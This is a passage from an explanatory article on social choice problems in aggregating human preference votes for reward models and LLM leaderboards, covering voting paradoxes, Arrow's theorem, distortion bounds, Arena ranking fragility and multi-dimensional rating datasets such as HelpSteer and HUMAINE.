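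Both results are counted correctly. If the developer wants the answer that most people prefer overall, B is the right choice. But the developer would be wrong to infer from B's win that raters found it more accurate, and then to train the next model to imitate how B handles facts.

The full paradox is rare. *On the Probability of the Ostrogorski Paradox* (Gehrlein and Merlin, 2021) calculates that in a large electorate its probability never reaches 2% with three issues and is nearly zero with four. Small panels are no more prone to it. With three dimensions, it can't happen with three or four raters. With five, it occurs in 120 of the 32,768 possible patterns of choices, so its probability would be 0.4% if the raters chose by tossing coins.

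The answer that wins a majority vote can still lose on most of the dimensions being judged. If three raters compared two answers on three dimensions by tossing coins, and each voted for the answer that won more of their tosses, the overall winner would lose two or more dimensions 14% of the time. Real judgments should conflict less often, because an answer that is better in one respect is often better in others. Raters also don't have to weigh the dimensions equally, and someone who cares mainly about accuracy may vote for an answer that is worse in every other way.

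A related problem arises when a rule connects the judgments. Suppose a developer will release an answer only if it is both accurate and safe. Rater 1 thinks it is both, rater 2 thinks it is accurate but unsafe, and rater 3 thinks it is safe but inaccurate. One two-to-one majority finds the answer accurate and another finds it safe, so under the rule the developer would release it. But raters 2 and 3 would each withhold it, so a direct vote on release would go two to one against. The developer has to decide in advance whether to count votes on each criterion or on the release itself.

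In *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*, Mongin (2012) traces the problem to two sources. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed that a court can reach opposite verdicts depending on whether its judges vote on each issue or on the outcome, which became known as the doctrinal paradox. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit generalized it into the discursive dilemma, in which a group's majority judgments are logically inconsistent, and proved in 2002 that majority voting isn't the only cause. *Two aggregation paradoxes in social decision making* (Pigozzi, 2005) compares the discursive dilemma with the Ostrogorski paradox, in which the result depends on the level at which people vote.

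### How pooled votes can pass over the majority's favorite

The problems so far can arise with only two answers. With three or more, the way the votes are combined can change the winner. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example in which five people rank three colors. Two of them rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. If all five vote on every pair, the results are:

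| Pair | Votes |
|---|---|
| Blue against red | 3–2 |
| Blue against green | 3–2 |
| Red against green | 5–0 |

Blue wins a head-to-head majority vote against each of the other options, which makes it the Condorcet winner. It is also the first choice of three of the five people. But of the 15 votes, red has 7, blue has 6 and green has 2, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes ranks red first.

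The reason lies in how the fitting works. The scores that make the votes most probable are those for which each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If every pair has the same number of votes, this means that for each option a:

sum over the other options b of P(a beats b) = sum over the other options b of the share of votes a won against b

Suppose the model scores red above blue. It then gives red a better chance than blue against green, and a better than even chance against blue itself, so red's predicted total is higher than blue's. Since predicted and actual totals are equal, red's actual total is higher too. The scores therefore rank the options by their average share of votes won.

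That order is the one given by the Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. In its usual form, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice out of three, 1 to their second and 0 to their last, and the totals are again 7, 6 and 2. In the color example, the fitted model predicts that red would beat blue 58% of the time, but red won 40% of the votes between them. The model can't match all three pairs at once, and red's 5–0 win over green raises red's score.

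Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that reward models rank answers by Borda count, assuming that the developer compares all pairs equally often, has unlimited votes and can give each answer any score. If the developer compares some answers more often than others, the Borda count changes with the sampling. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups of people, one that strongly prefers the first of three answers and one that strongly prefers the second. Raising the third answer's share of the sample from 2% to 4% moves the first answer into top place, ahead of the second, even though nobody's preferences have changed. This happens even with unlimited votes, so collecting more data would not help.

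They found the same sensitivity in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. Using a standard model of choice to estimate preferences, they calculated that the Borda count would put "not too likely" first, although it was only the second or third choice of each political group. A small change in how often each option appeared in comparisons changed the winner.

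In the color example, blue beats red 3–2 without green, but red comes first when green is added, even though nobody's opinion of red and blue has changed. Voting theorists say that a rule that allows this violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The rule also gives people a reason to vote dishonestly, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. If two of blue's three supporters pretended to like green more than red, red's total would fall to 5 and blue would win with 6.

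Red may still be the better choice. Nobody ranks it last, but two people rank blue last. If those two strongly dislike blue and the other three only slightly prefer it, red would be better on average. A majority vote ignores the gap between first and last place, which the Borda count treats as a rough sign of strong feeling.

A majority vote is only a rough sign of how much readers benefit from an output. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equal groups of readers. One loves long summaries, one loves short ones and one slightly prefers medium length. Long and short summaries would each benefit readers more on average, but the medium one has the highest Borda count, by a very small margin. Majority labels would not solve this, because the medium summary in the example wins 50.3% of votes against each of the others. With enough raters, the majority label would record both near-ties as clear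 wins.

### What majority labels put right

Majority labels do help in the color example, however. If the developer takes a majority on each pair before fitting the model, blue has two wins, red has one and green has none, so blue comes first. Red led the pooled count because of its large 5–0 win over green, but 5–0 and 3–2 wins get the same majority label. Discarding the margin was a loss earlier, but here it keeps the majority's favorite in first place.

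*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that whenever raters have ranked all the answers, fitting the Bradley-Terry model to one majority label per pair ranks the answers by how many head-to-head votes they win. This method, called the Copeland rule, always puts a Condorcet winner (an answer that beats every other head-to-head) first if there is one, and never ranks an answer below another that everyone likes less.

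Xiao and colleagues also argue that much ordinary practice already has part of this advantage. Developers often collect only one vote per pair to save money, and a single vote is always unanimous. With one vote on every pair, the reward model will again rank a Condorcet winner first. Xiao and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why training on human preferences works so well despite its theoretical faults, but they concede that the benefit is largely an accident of tight budgets.

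The explanation is weaker than the theorem because, with one vote per pair, the theorem protects the winner of the recorded votes, which may not be the public's favorite. If a large public splits over the three colors as the five people did, and one randomly chosen person judges each pair, blue wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and red wins both of its own 40% of the time. In the remaining 24%, each color wins once. With separate panels of 11 voting on each pair, blue comes first 57% of the time and red 25%. Majority labels therefore protect the majority's favorite only when panels are large or the public is fairly united.

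Reward models add another complication. They must be able to score new text, so they rely on features that answers share and can't give every answer an independent score. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study models whose score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and test them against two axioms, or conditions that a reasonable rule should meet. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer ranks higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the model can produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, it does so.

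Bradley-Terry fitting fails both conditions in this setting. Each weight affects many answers at once, so the best overall fit can put a pair in the wrong order even when every rater agrees about it. Taking majorities first satisfies the second condition, but Ge and colleagues prove that any rule of this kind that uses only the majority's choice on each pair must sometimes violate the first. They designed a more complicated rule that meets both. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) mentions a simpler fix by Hollender and Kraiczy, who changed how much each comparison counts in the Bradley-Terry fit. These proofs show that failures can occur, but not how often they occur in a working reward model.

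### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

Majority labels sometimes produce no overall winner. In another example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, Ana ranks red first, then blue, then green. Bob ranks green first, then red, then blue, and Carla ranks blue first, then green, then red. Red beats blue 2–1, blue beats green 2–1 and green beats red 2–1. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Condorcet discovered this problem too, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* treats it as the origin of a central theme in the field, that majority rule is a plausible method with surprising problems.

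No set of scores can reproduce a cycle. The Bradley-Terry model predicts a two-thirds win only when the score gap is log 2, or 0.69. As Dong and colleagues explain, the three gaps around the cycle would have to add up to 2.08, but the gaps around any loop of three scores add up to zero. The best fit gives all three colors the same score and predicts a tie for every pair. In training, chance would probably leave one color slightly ahead, and the language model would then learn to favor it for no good reason.

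A reward model may avoid some preference cycles because it can't represent the differences between answers, but it then also loses real information about what people like. Dong and colleagues prove that a model's avoidable error is the sum of two parts, one from distinctions it can't represent and one from preferences that no single score can fit. Giving the model more detailed features tends to reduce the first part and increase the second. In experiments with ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

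If three people rank three answers at random, a cycle appears in 12 of 216 cases, or 5.6%. The probability that some three answers form a cycle rises with the number of answers, and *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that it approaches 100% when rankings are random. This is less worrying than it sounds because people don't rank answers at random, and a cycle among three poor answers does no harm if everyone agrees on the best one.

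In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that such trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. His theorem concerns any rule that turns individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. It says that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people submit, and always produces a consistent ranking.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
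- The group's order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

The Borda count fails the third condition, as green's effect on red and blue showed. Majority voting on each pair fails the first, because it can produce a cycle. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes existing voting rules as compromises between ideals that can't all be met. Methods for training reward models are compromises of the same kind.

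*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) presents Arrow's theorem and a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen as fundamental limits on training AI with human feedback. Sen proved that a rule that accepts any preferences and respects unanimous ones can guarantee at most one person the final say over their own private affairs.

Arrow's theorem applies only to choices among three or more answers. It shows that every rule for combining preferences fails for some set of preferences, not that combining them is pointless or that all rules are equally bad. The sets that cause failure may be rare in practice. For example, if each rater has an ideal length and likes an answer less the further it is from that length, majority votes between answers of different lengths can't form a cycle. This is encouraging because length was the most common source of disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' data.

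Arrow's theorem also assumes that the only information available is people's rankings of the options. It doesn't rule out methods that compare how strongly different people hold their preferences, or methods that choose between answers at random, such as maximal lotteries. The theorem concerns a fixed list of options, which is one of the differences Dai and Fleisig identify between elections and AI training. A reward model that misjudges new answers may be a bigger problem for a developer than a voting rule that breaks one of Arrow's conditions.

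### How much benefit can voting lose?

The axioms show whether a rule can go wrong, but not how much harm it does. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the harm. They suppose that each answer gives each person a benefit between 0 and 1, and define distortion as:

distortion = average benefit of the best answer / average benefit of the answer the rule picks

A rule's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take across all populations, assuming unlimited votes. A value of 1 means the rule always finds the best answer, while a value of 2 means that in the worst case people get half the benefit they could have had.

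Each person in this model votes according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference in benefit multiplied by β in place of the difference in scores. The higher β is, the more reliably people choose the answer that is better for them. For Bradley-Terry fitting on pooled votes, which is the Borda count, Gölz and colleagues prove that distortion is at most:

(β/2 × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)))²

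At β = 2, this bound is about 1.72, so the winner provides at least 58% of the best possible average benefit. When each person makes one comparison and there are many options, no voting rule can guarantee a distortion below the same expression without the square.

| β | Chance that someone who gains 1 from A and 0 from B picks A | Lowest distortion any rule can guarantee | Highest possible distortion for Borda |
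|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99% | 2.53 | 6.42 |

The bounds get worse as people choose more reliably (as β rises). When β is low, people with a slight preference vote almost at random and people with a strong one vote more predictably, so vote shares contain some information about how strong preferences are. When β is high, nearly everyone picks their favorite every time, so a slight preference looks the same as a strong one.

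At β = 2, two answers can tie in a vote even when one gives people more benefit on average. Suppose 20.6% of people gain 1 from answer A and nothing from B, while the other 79.4% gain 0.2 from B and nothing from A. The votes tie because the smaller group votes for A 88% of the time, while the larger group votes for B only 60% of the time. But A's average benefit is 0.206 and B's is 0.159. A developer who sees a tie and picks B gives up almost a quarter of the available benefit, and collecting more anonymous votes wouldn't reveal the mistake.

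These figures describe the worst possible population, so 1.72 is a ceiling and typical losses could be far smaller. No one knows the right value of β for chatbot users either. But when developers train a language model on a reward model's scores, they usually also penalize it for moving too far from its original behavior. The Borda bound doesn't account for this penalty, which can force a choice between two answers that raters seldom compared, where the reward model's ranking is least reliable. Gölz and colleagues prove that distortion can then grow exponentially with β.

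The 1.72 bound applies to pooled votes, not to majority labels. Majority labels would guarantee that a Condorcet winner comes first, but that winner can be a poor choice on average, as the medium-length summary was. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the Copeland rule would pick more useful options than the Borda count in practice.

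## How much do voting's weaknesses change public model rankings?

A voting rule that can produce very bad rankings in theory may still rank real models sensibly, because a leaderboard combines thousands of votes and many errors cancel out. Studies of real leaderboards suggest that the broad order is fairly stable, but the order near the top changes with who votes, what they ask and which versions of a model developers submit.

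### Replacing the crowd with experts

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, tested whether a ranking depends on who judges the answers. MultiPref contains answers from six models, and two crowdworkers and two screened experts rated each pair. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs, so half of the expert "majorities" depend on a tie-breaking rule. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts. The crowdworkers and experts gave different labels to 23.6% of these pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. MT-Bench, an older benchmark, was judged by its own authors and by recruited experts. These two groups chose opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 items where each group agreed internally.

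Even so, the six models in each dataset ranked in the same order whichever pool's votes Jha used. A verdict that wrongly favors a model on one prompt can cancel out one that wrongly counts against it on another.

The 9.2% could have occurred even if experts and crowdworkers had the same preferences. If every rater in both pools independently picked the more popular answer 82% of the time, two unanimous pairs would still contradict each other about 9% of the time. With only two experts per item, Jha couldn't check how often one pair of experts would contradict another. The models' win rates are better evidence of a real difference. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed them by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Each model appeared in about 3,500 comparisons, so chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about one point.

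### Would a longer ranking survive?

Six models leave little room for anything to move, so Jha estimated what would happen on a longer leaderboard. Two neighboring models trade places if the change of pool helps the lower one by more than the gap between them. The difference between two models' shifts has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. If it follows a normal distribution, the chance of a swap across a gap of g points is:

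p = 1 − Φ(g / 2.6)

Here Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. The closest pair in MultiPref was 0.8 points apart, so it had a 38% chance of swapping, but it did not swap.

For a leaderboard of K models, Jha kept the distance from first to last place at 20.1 points and spaced the models evenly, so each gap is 20.1/(K − 1) points. If each neighboring pair swaps independently with probability p, the chance that at least one pair swaps is 1 − (1 − p)^(K − 1).

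| Models | Gap between neighbors | Chance that a given pair swaps | Chance that at least one pair swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 20% | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 34% | 0.9997 |

This assumes that the shifts are independent and would be just as large on a longer leaderboard, which is a lot to infer from six models. Jha points out that models on real leaderboards cluster more tightly, which would make swaps more likely. As a check, Jha resampled the MultiPref items and found that at least one model changed places 28% of the time, as the formula predicts. But the formula assumes even gaps of 4 points, while the real gaps were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5. With the real gaps, the formula gives about 0.6, so the match is partly a coincidence and the formula may overstate the risk.

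A single swap is also a small change. Under the same assumptions, the expert and crowd rankings of 20 models would still have a correlation of about 0.95. The order at the top of a leaderboard is easier to change. When two models are almost evenly matched, 1.9 percentage points of win rate equals about 13 points on Arena's scale, and only 26 points separated first place from tenth in November 2026. A change of voter pool that shifted scores by that much could easily reorder the top ten, but it is unlikely to lift the hundredth model into it.

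Individual labels don't benefit from this averaging, which matters when developers use them to test AI judges. Jha ran three judges, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, on a sample of MultiPref. On items where swapping the positions of the two answers didn't change a judge's verdict, all three agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. Over all items the gaps were smaller, at 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of them were within the margin of error. Developers who report that a judge "agrees with humans" should therefore say whether they mean the crowd or experts. The order of the answers mattered more than the choice between crowd and experts, since swapping it reversed the judges' verdicts on 24% to 45% of items.

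### Removing two votes

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few votes someone would have to delete to change a leaderboard. They estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, deleted the votes that most helped the leader, and refitted the Bradley-Terry model to confirm the result. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, deleting two put a different version of GPT-4 in first place.

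In both votes, the second-placed version, GPT-4-1106-preview, lost to much weaker models, which ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these have a large effect on the fit because a vote changes the scores in proportion to how far the result is from the prediction. Losing to a model that almost never wins can count nearly twice as much as losing to an equal.

| Dataset | Votes or games deleted to change first place | Share of the total |
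|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

This differs from ordinary sampling error, which is how much the scores would change if a different random group of people had voted. The method looks for the most damaging of the about 1.65 billion possible pairs among those 57,477 votes. Deleting two votes at random would almost never have the same effect.

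The share of votes needed to overturn a result also falls as a dataset grows, even if the statistical evidence is equally strong. Suppose A beats B by 5,100 votes to 4,900. The lead of 200 is twice its standard error of 100, about the usual threshold for significance, and deleting 201 of A's wins (2% of the votes) would reverse it. With a million votes, an equally significant lead would be 2,000, and deleting about 0.2% of the votes would reverse it. A small percentage alone is therefore not a sign of bad data. Professional basketball looks more fragile by this measure than most of the AI leaderboards, even though nobody disputes who won each game.

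Deleting only two votes can change which model ranks first when the top two are practically tied. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because it uses expert raters and carefully written questions. But its smaller size and the larger gap between its top two models could explain much of the difference.

Worst-case results matter more if someone is trying to manipulate the ranking. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a few hundred planted votes among 1.7 million significantly changed the top places. For a reader who only wants to know which model is better, the margins of error are already an adequate warning. On a late-2026 version of its text ranking, Arena gave the leader 1,526 ± 10 points and the runner-up 1,522 ± 5, and listed a possible range of first to third for both. The range for the model in twentieth place was 11th to 32nd. The leader had only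 4,273 votes, while one older Anthropic model had almost 195,000.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

Margins of error assume that a model's score is not the best of several attempts. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that some developers tested many unreleased versions on Arena and published only the scores they liked. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they disclosed this. They collected about 5,800 Arena votes between January and March 2025 and identified 27 private versions from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories.

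Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if every version is equally good, because the highest score probably benefited from luck. Singh and colleagues simulated this and reported a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions, although a summary box in the same paper gives about 100 points from 10. Arena replied that the researchers had arbitrarily chosen the spread of scores in their simulation. It put the true gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said the gain would shrink to zero as new votes came in.

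Arena's estimate of an 11-point gain from testing 50 equally good versions is reasonable for luck alone. The best of 50 such versions will, on average, score 2.25 standard errors too high, so an 11-point gain implies a standard error of about 5 points and a margin of about ±10, which matches what Arena publishes for models with around 4,000 votes. A 50-point gain from 20 versions would require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points. That is far too much for luck, so the larger gain also reflects real differences in how much voters like the versions.

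If Arena kept the original 3,000 votes and added 27,000 new ones, a lucky gain of 11 points would fall to about 1, but a version that voters truly prefer would keep its lead. Arena considers this a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But the version Arena's voters like best may not be the best for other purposes, and a developer with 27 attempts is more likely to find that version than a developer with one.

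Singh and colleagues also ran a small test on Arena, submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of roughly ±20, so the 17-point gap could easily be due to chance, as Arena pointed out. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. Chance is less likely to explain that 38-point gap, though two models are too few to rule it out.

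The Llama 4 case shows how large a real difference can be. Meta entered an "experimental" version of its Maverick model on Arena, not the version it released to the public. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". In an example ranking from *Arena-Rank*, by LMArena (as Arena was then called), the experimental version is just below Grok 3 and just above Gemini 2.5 Flash. On Arena's text ranking of 22 November 2026, Grok 3 was 158th, Gemini 2.5 Flash was 161st, and the public Maverick was 260th. Gemini 2.5 Flash led the public Maverick by about 80 points, many times what chance could explain.

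Singh and colleagues also warned that developers can train on what Arena's visitors ask. They estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment is good evidence that developers can train for Arena's kind of prompt, but it doesn't show how many points they would gain in the public rankings.

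### What Arena's rules now allow

Arena disputed that its testing policy had been secret or favored large companies, saying that it had published the policy in March 2024 and had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. It still changed some rules. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, a model whose developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel would carry a "provisional" label until the public model had 2,000 new votes. In September 2025, LMArena replaced this with a "preliminary" label for every model that had gone through anonymous testing, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025).

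Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keep that label until a model has "enough fresh votes", without giving a number. Models need at least 1,000 votes before they appear. A developer who wants a score on the leaderboard before release must confirm in writing that the public model will be identical, and Arena removes the model if it differs. This requirement directly addresses what happened with Llama 4.

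Developers may still test as many private versions as Arena has capacity for, see the results privately and withdraw versions they don't want. Singh and colleagues asked Arena to set a public limit, such as three versions at a time, and publish every score. The current rules correct for luck but still let developers search for the version that voters like best.

### Adjusting for style

Voters may like an answer partly for its length and layout. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced a way to estimate these effects and subtract them. They added terms for style to the Bradley-Terry model, which for length alone gives:

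log(P(A beats B) / P(B beats A)) = rA − rB + γ × (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

As before, rA and rB are the models' scores, and γ measures how much voters favor longer answers. The difference in length is divided by the total length, so a 20-word gap matters more between answers of 20 and 40 words than between answers of 500 and 520. Suppose γ is 1 and two equally good models write 600 and 300 words. The last term is then 0.33, which raises the longer answer's chance of winning from 50% to 58%.

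The model scores and γ are estimated together. The same two models are compared on many prompts, and which one writes the longer answer varies. If the longer answer tends to win regardless of which model wrote it, γ is higher, and models that always write long answers get less credit for their wins. The full version has similar terms for headings, bold text and lists, but length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose considerably.

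Arena's default ranking now includes the adjustment, which still changes the order of models. In autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 was 22 points ahead of Claude Fable 5 on a version without the adjustment, but it was 2 points behind on the default ranking a few weeks later. The adjustment can therefore shift the gap between two models by 24 points, nearly the distance between first and tenth place, even when both come from the same company.

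The method can't separate the effect of length from the effects of the qualities that come with it. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang give the example of an answer that explains its reasoning step by step, which makes it both longer and better. Removing the advantage of length may also remove some of the credit for the reasoning. The effect of any style that the terms don't measure, such as flattery or a confident tone, stays in the score. The method also uses only one γ for everybody, although Zhang and colleagues found that people often disagree about how long an answer should be.

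It is also debatable whether a preference for style is a bias. If people find a well-organized answer easier to use, it makes sense for them to prefer it. A buyer may want to see both the unadjusted ranking, which reflects the choices people made, and the adjusted one, which estimates the choices they would make if both answers looked alike.

The same technique can correct for other influences. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that also adjusts for how long answers take to load. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) says that since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from ordinary chats that it turns into comparisons. In these comparisons, voters favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been chatting with, so Arena added a term to correct for each preference.

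### Different prompts, different winners

A model's overall score is an average over whatever prompts people submit, so it can change when the mix of prompts does. Suppose a model wins 60% of its votes on coding prompts and 45% on everything else. If 30% of prompts are about coding, it wins 49.5% of its votes overall. If 40% are, it wins 51%, even though the model and people's opinions of it are the same. The chats that Arena began counting in May 2026 contain more coding and harder prompts than its other votes, so the mix of prompts affects the real ranking too.

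In *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), Jung, Lee and colleagues sorted 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025 into 53 types of prompt and ranked 53 models on each. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI. Rankings for some types, such as home maintenance, were almost the same as the overall ranking, with correlations above 0.93, but the correlation was 0.70 for building web pages and 0.60 for processing and analyzing data. None of Anthropic's eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics.

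Some of this variation is noise. An average prompt type has about 2,600 votes, or roughly 70 per model once ties are excluded, and a win rate based on 70 votes has a margin of about ±12 percentage points. Arena's own rankings by prompt type have the same problem. The leader of one had 605 votes and a margin of ±25 points. But MiniMax-M1's record in mathematics, 138 wins and 30 losses, is too strong to be luck. Someone choosing a model for one kind of work should look at the ranking for that work if the margins are small enough to separate the candidates.

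Voters learn very little about the models from other prompts. Over 1,000 prompts were simple greetings, and voters still picked a winner 79% of the time. In another 205, users asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", a well-known trick question for chatbots.

Votes on mathematics questions can also be checked for validity, because many of these questions have a correct answer. Jung and colleagues had two AI models grade the answers to such questions and kept the 2,143 comparisons on which the graders agreed. Both answers were correct in 67% of these comparisons, yet voters picked a winner in 56% of those cases, perhaps because they liked one explanation better. Only one answer was correct in 23% of the comparisons, and voters chose it 74% of the time. They tended to choose the wrong answer when questions involved complex formulas or precise calculations, such as discounts,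 taxes and square roots. Collecting more votes would make the ranking more precise but would not correct this error. In 2026, Arena launched a separate ranking that takes factual accuracy into account.

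## Does scoring several qualities separately show what one vote hides?

An Arena voter who picks the wrong answer to a mathematics question may have liked its explanation better, but the vote doesn't record that. In the Ostrogorski paradox, most voters can prefer an answer on each of accuracy, clarity and tone, and it can still lose the overall vote. Asking raters about each quality separately helps only if they can judge one quality without being swayed by the others, which they often can't do.

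### General dimensions or task-specific skills

Anyone who wants separate scores has to choose the dimensions, define them, pick a scale and decide whether to combine the results. The biggest design choice is whether every answer is scored on the same few dimensions or each prompt gets its own set.

Raters for Nvidia's *HelpSteer* dataset (2023) scored 37,000 answers for overall helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) kept these five dimensions.

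| Dimension | Weighted kappa at first | Weighted kappa in the final data | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.79 | – |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.06 |

Agreement rose partly because Wang and colleagues clarified their guidelines and partly because they removed ratings that disagreed. When more than three raters had scored an answer, they kept only the scores from the three who agreed most. They also removed raters who often differed from the rest. The final dataset excludes about half of all the ratings.

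Correctness and helpfulness are almost the same measurement in this data, with a correlation of 0.94. Wang and colleagues explain that nearly every answer was coherent (the average was 3.64 on a scale recorded as 0 to 4), so factual accuracy decided how helpful an answer was. That is plausible, but the correlation is suspiciously high. Weighted kappa behaves much like a correlation between two raters, so with a kappa of 0.79, the average helpfulness scores of two separate three-person panels would correlate at about 0.92. Correctness probably reached 0.94 because the same people gave both scores, so anything that influenced a rater's view of an answer affected both.

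Verbosity scores were almost unrelated to helpfulness scores, so these raters could distinguish long answers from good ones. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict all five scores, and argue that this helps keep it from scoring answers higher just for being long. The model, built on Llama 3 70B, picked the better answer in 88.8% of tests on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 79.1% for the same base model trained on an older dataset, Open Assistant. The datasets differ in many other ways, so the gain can't be credited to the extra scores alone.

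In *FLASK*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2023) listed 12 skills, including logical correctness, factuality, conciseness and harmlessness, and had GPT-4 choose the three that mattered most for each of 1,740 prompts. Human raters or an AI judge then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on only those three skills, using a reference answer and a description of what each score meant. The small open models Vicuna and Alpaca trailed GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard by much more on logic and knowledge than on other skills, whereas a single score would have shown only that they were worse overall.

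Scoring by skill also brought GPT-4's scores slightly closer to people's, with a rank correlation of 0.68 instead of 0.64 for a single overall score. When Ye and colleagues removed the description of each score, the correlation fell to 0.65. Most of the gain may therefore come from the descriptions rather than from scoring each skill separately.

The models in both projects are long out of date, but developers still have to choose between scoring skills selected for each task and scoring every answer on the same general dimensions. Selecting skills for each task spares raters from scoring irrelevant qualities, such as the logical efficiency of a condolence letter. But a model's average for harmlessness then covers only the prompts for which someone thought harmlessness mattered, whereas with general dimensions every average includes every answer.

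### Five verdicts from 23,404 people

The largest recent project of this kind, HUMAINE, uses general dimensions. It is a leaderboard that asks for five verdicts on each pair of models, and Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe it in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. All three work for Prolific, which sells access to research participants. They argue that leaderboards need representative participants, which favors their employer's business, but they have published the data for others to check.

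They recruited 23,404 people in 22 demographic groups, defined by age, ethnicity or political affiliation within the US or the UK. Each participant picked a topic and chatted with two of 28 unnamed models side by side, with every message going to both. After at least three turns, participants chose the better model or declared a tie on each of these:

- core task performance and reasoning
- communication style and presentation
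- interaction fluidity and adaptiveness
- trust, ethics and safety
- overall winner

This produced 119,890 verdicts, or about 24,000 on each question. To turn them into rankings, Petrova and colleagues used a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties:

P(A wins) = e^η / Z  
P(tie) = ν / Z  
P(B wins) = e^(−η) / Z  
where Z = e^η + e^(−η) + ν

Here η is A's advantage over B, and ν reflects how readily people declare a tie on that question. When two models are equally good, η is 0, so the chance of a tie is ν / (2 + ν). That chance is 10% when ν is 0.22 and 65% when ν is 3.7.

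Model A's advantage is the difference between the two models' general scores, plus adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. The method keeps these adjustments close to zero unless the data clearly support larger ones, which prevents small groups from producing extreme results. Petrova and colleagues then weighted the groups to match census figures.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. The leading models date from 2025, so the ranking matters less now than how it changed between questions. Grok 3 was second on task performance but eighth on both communication style and fluidity. Mistral's Magistral Medium was second on fluidity, seventh on task performance and 12th on trust.

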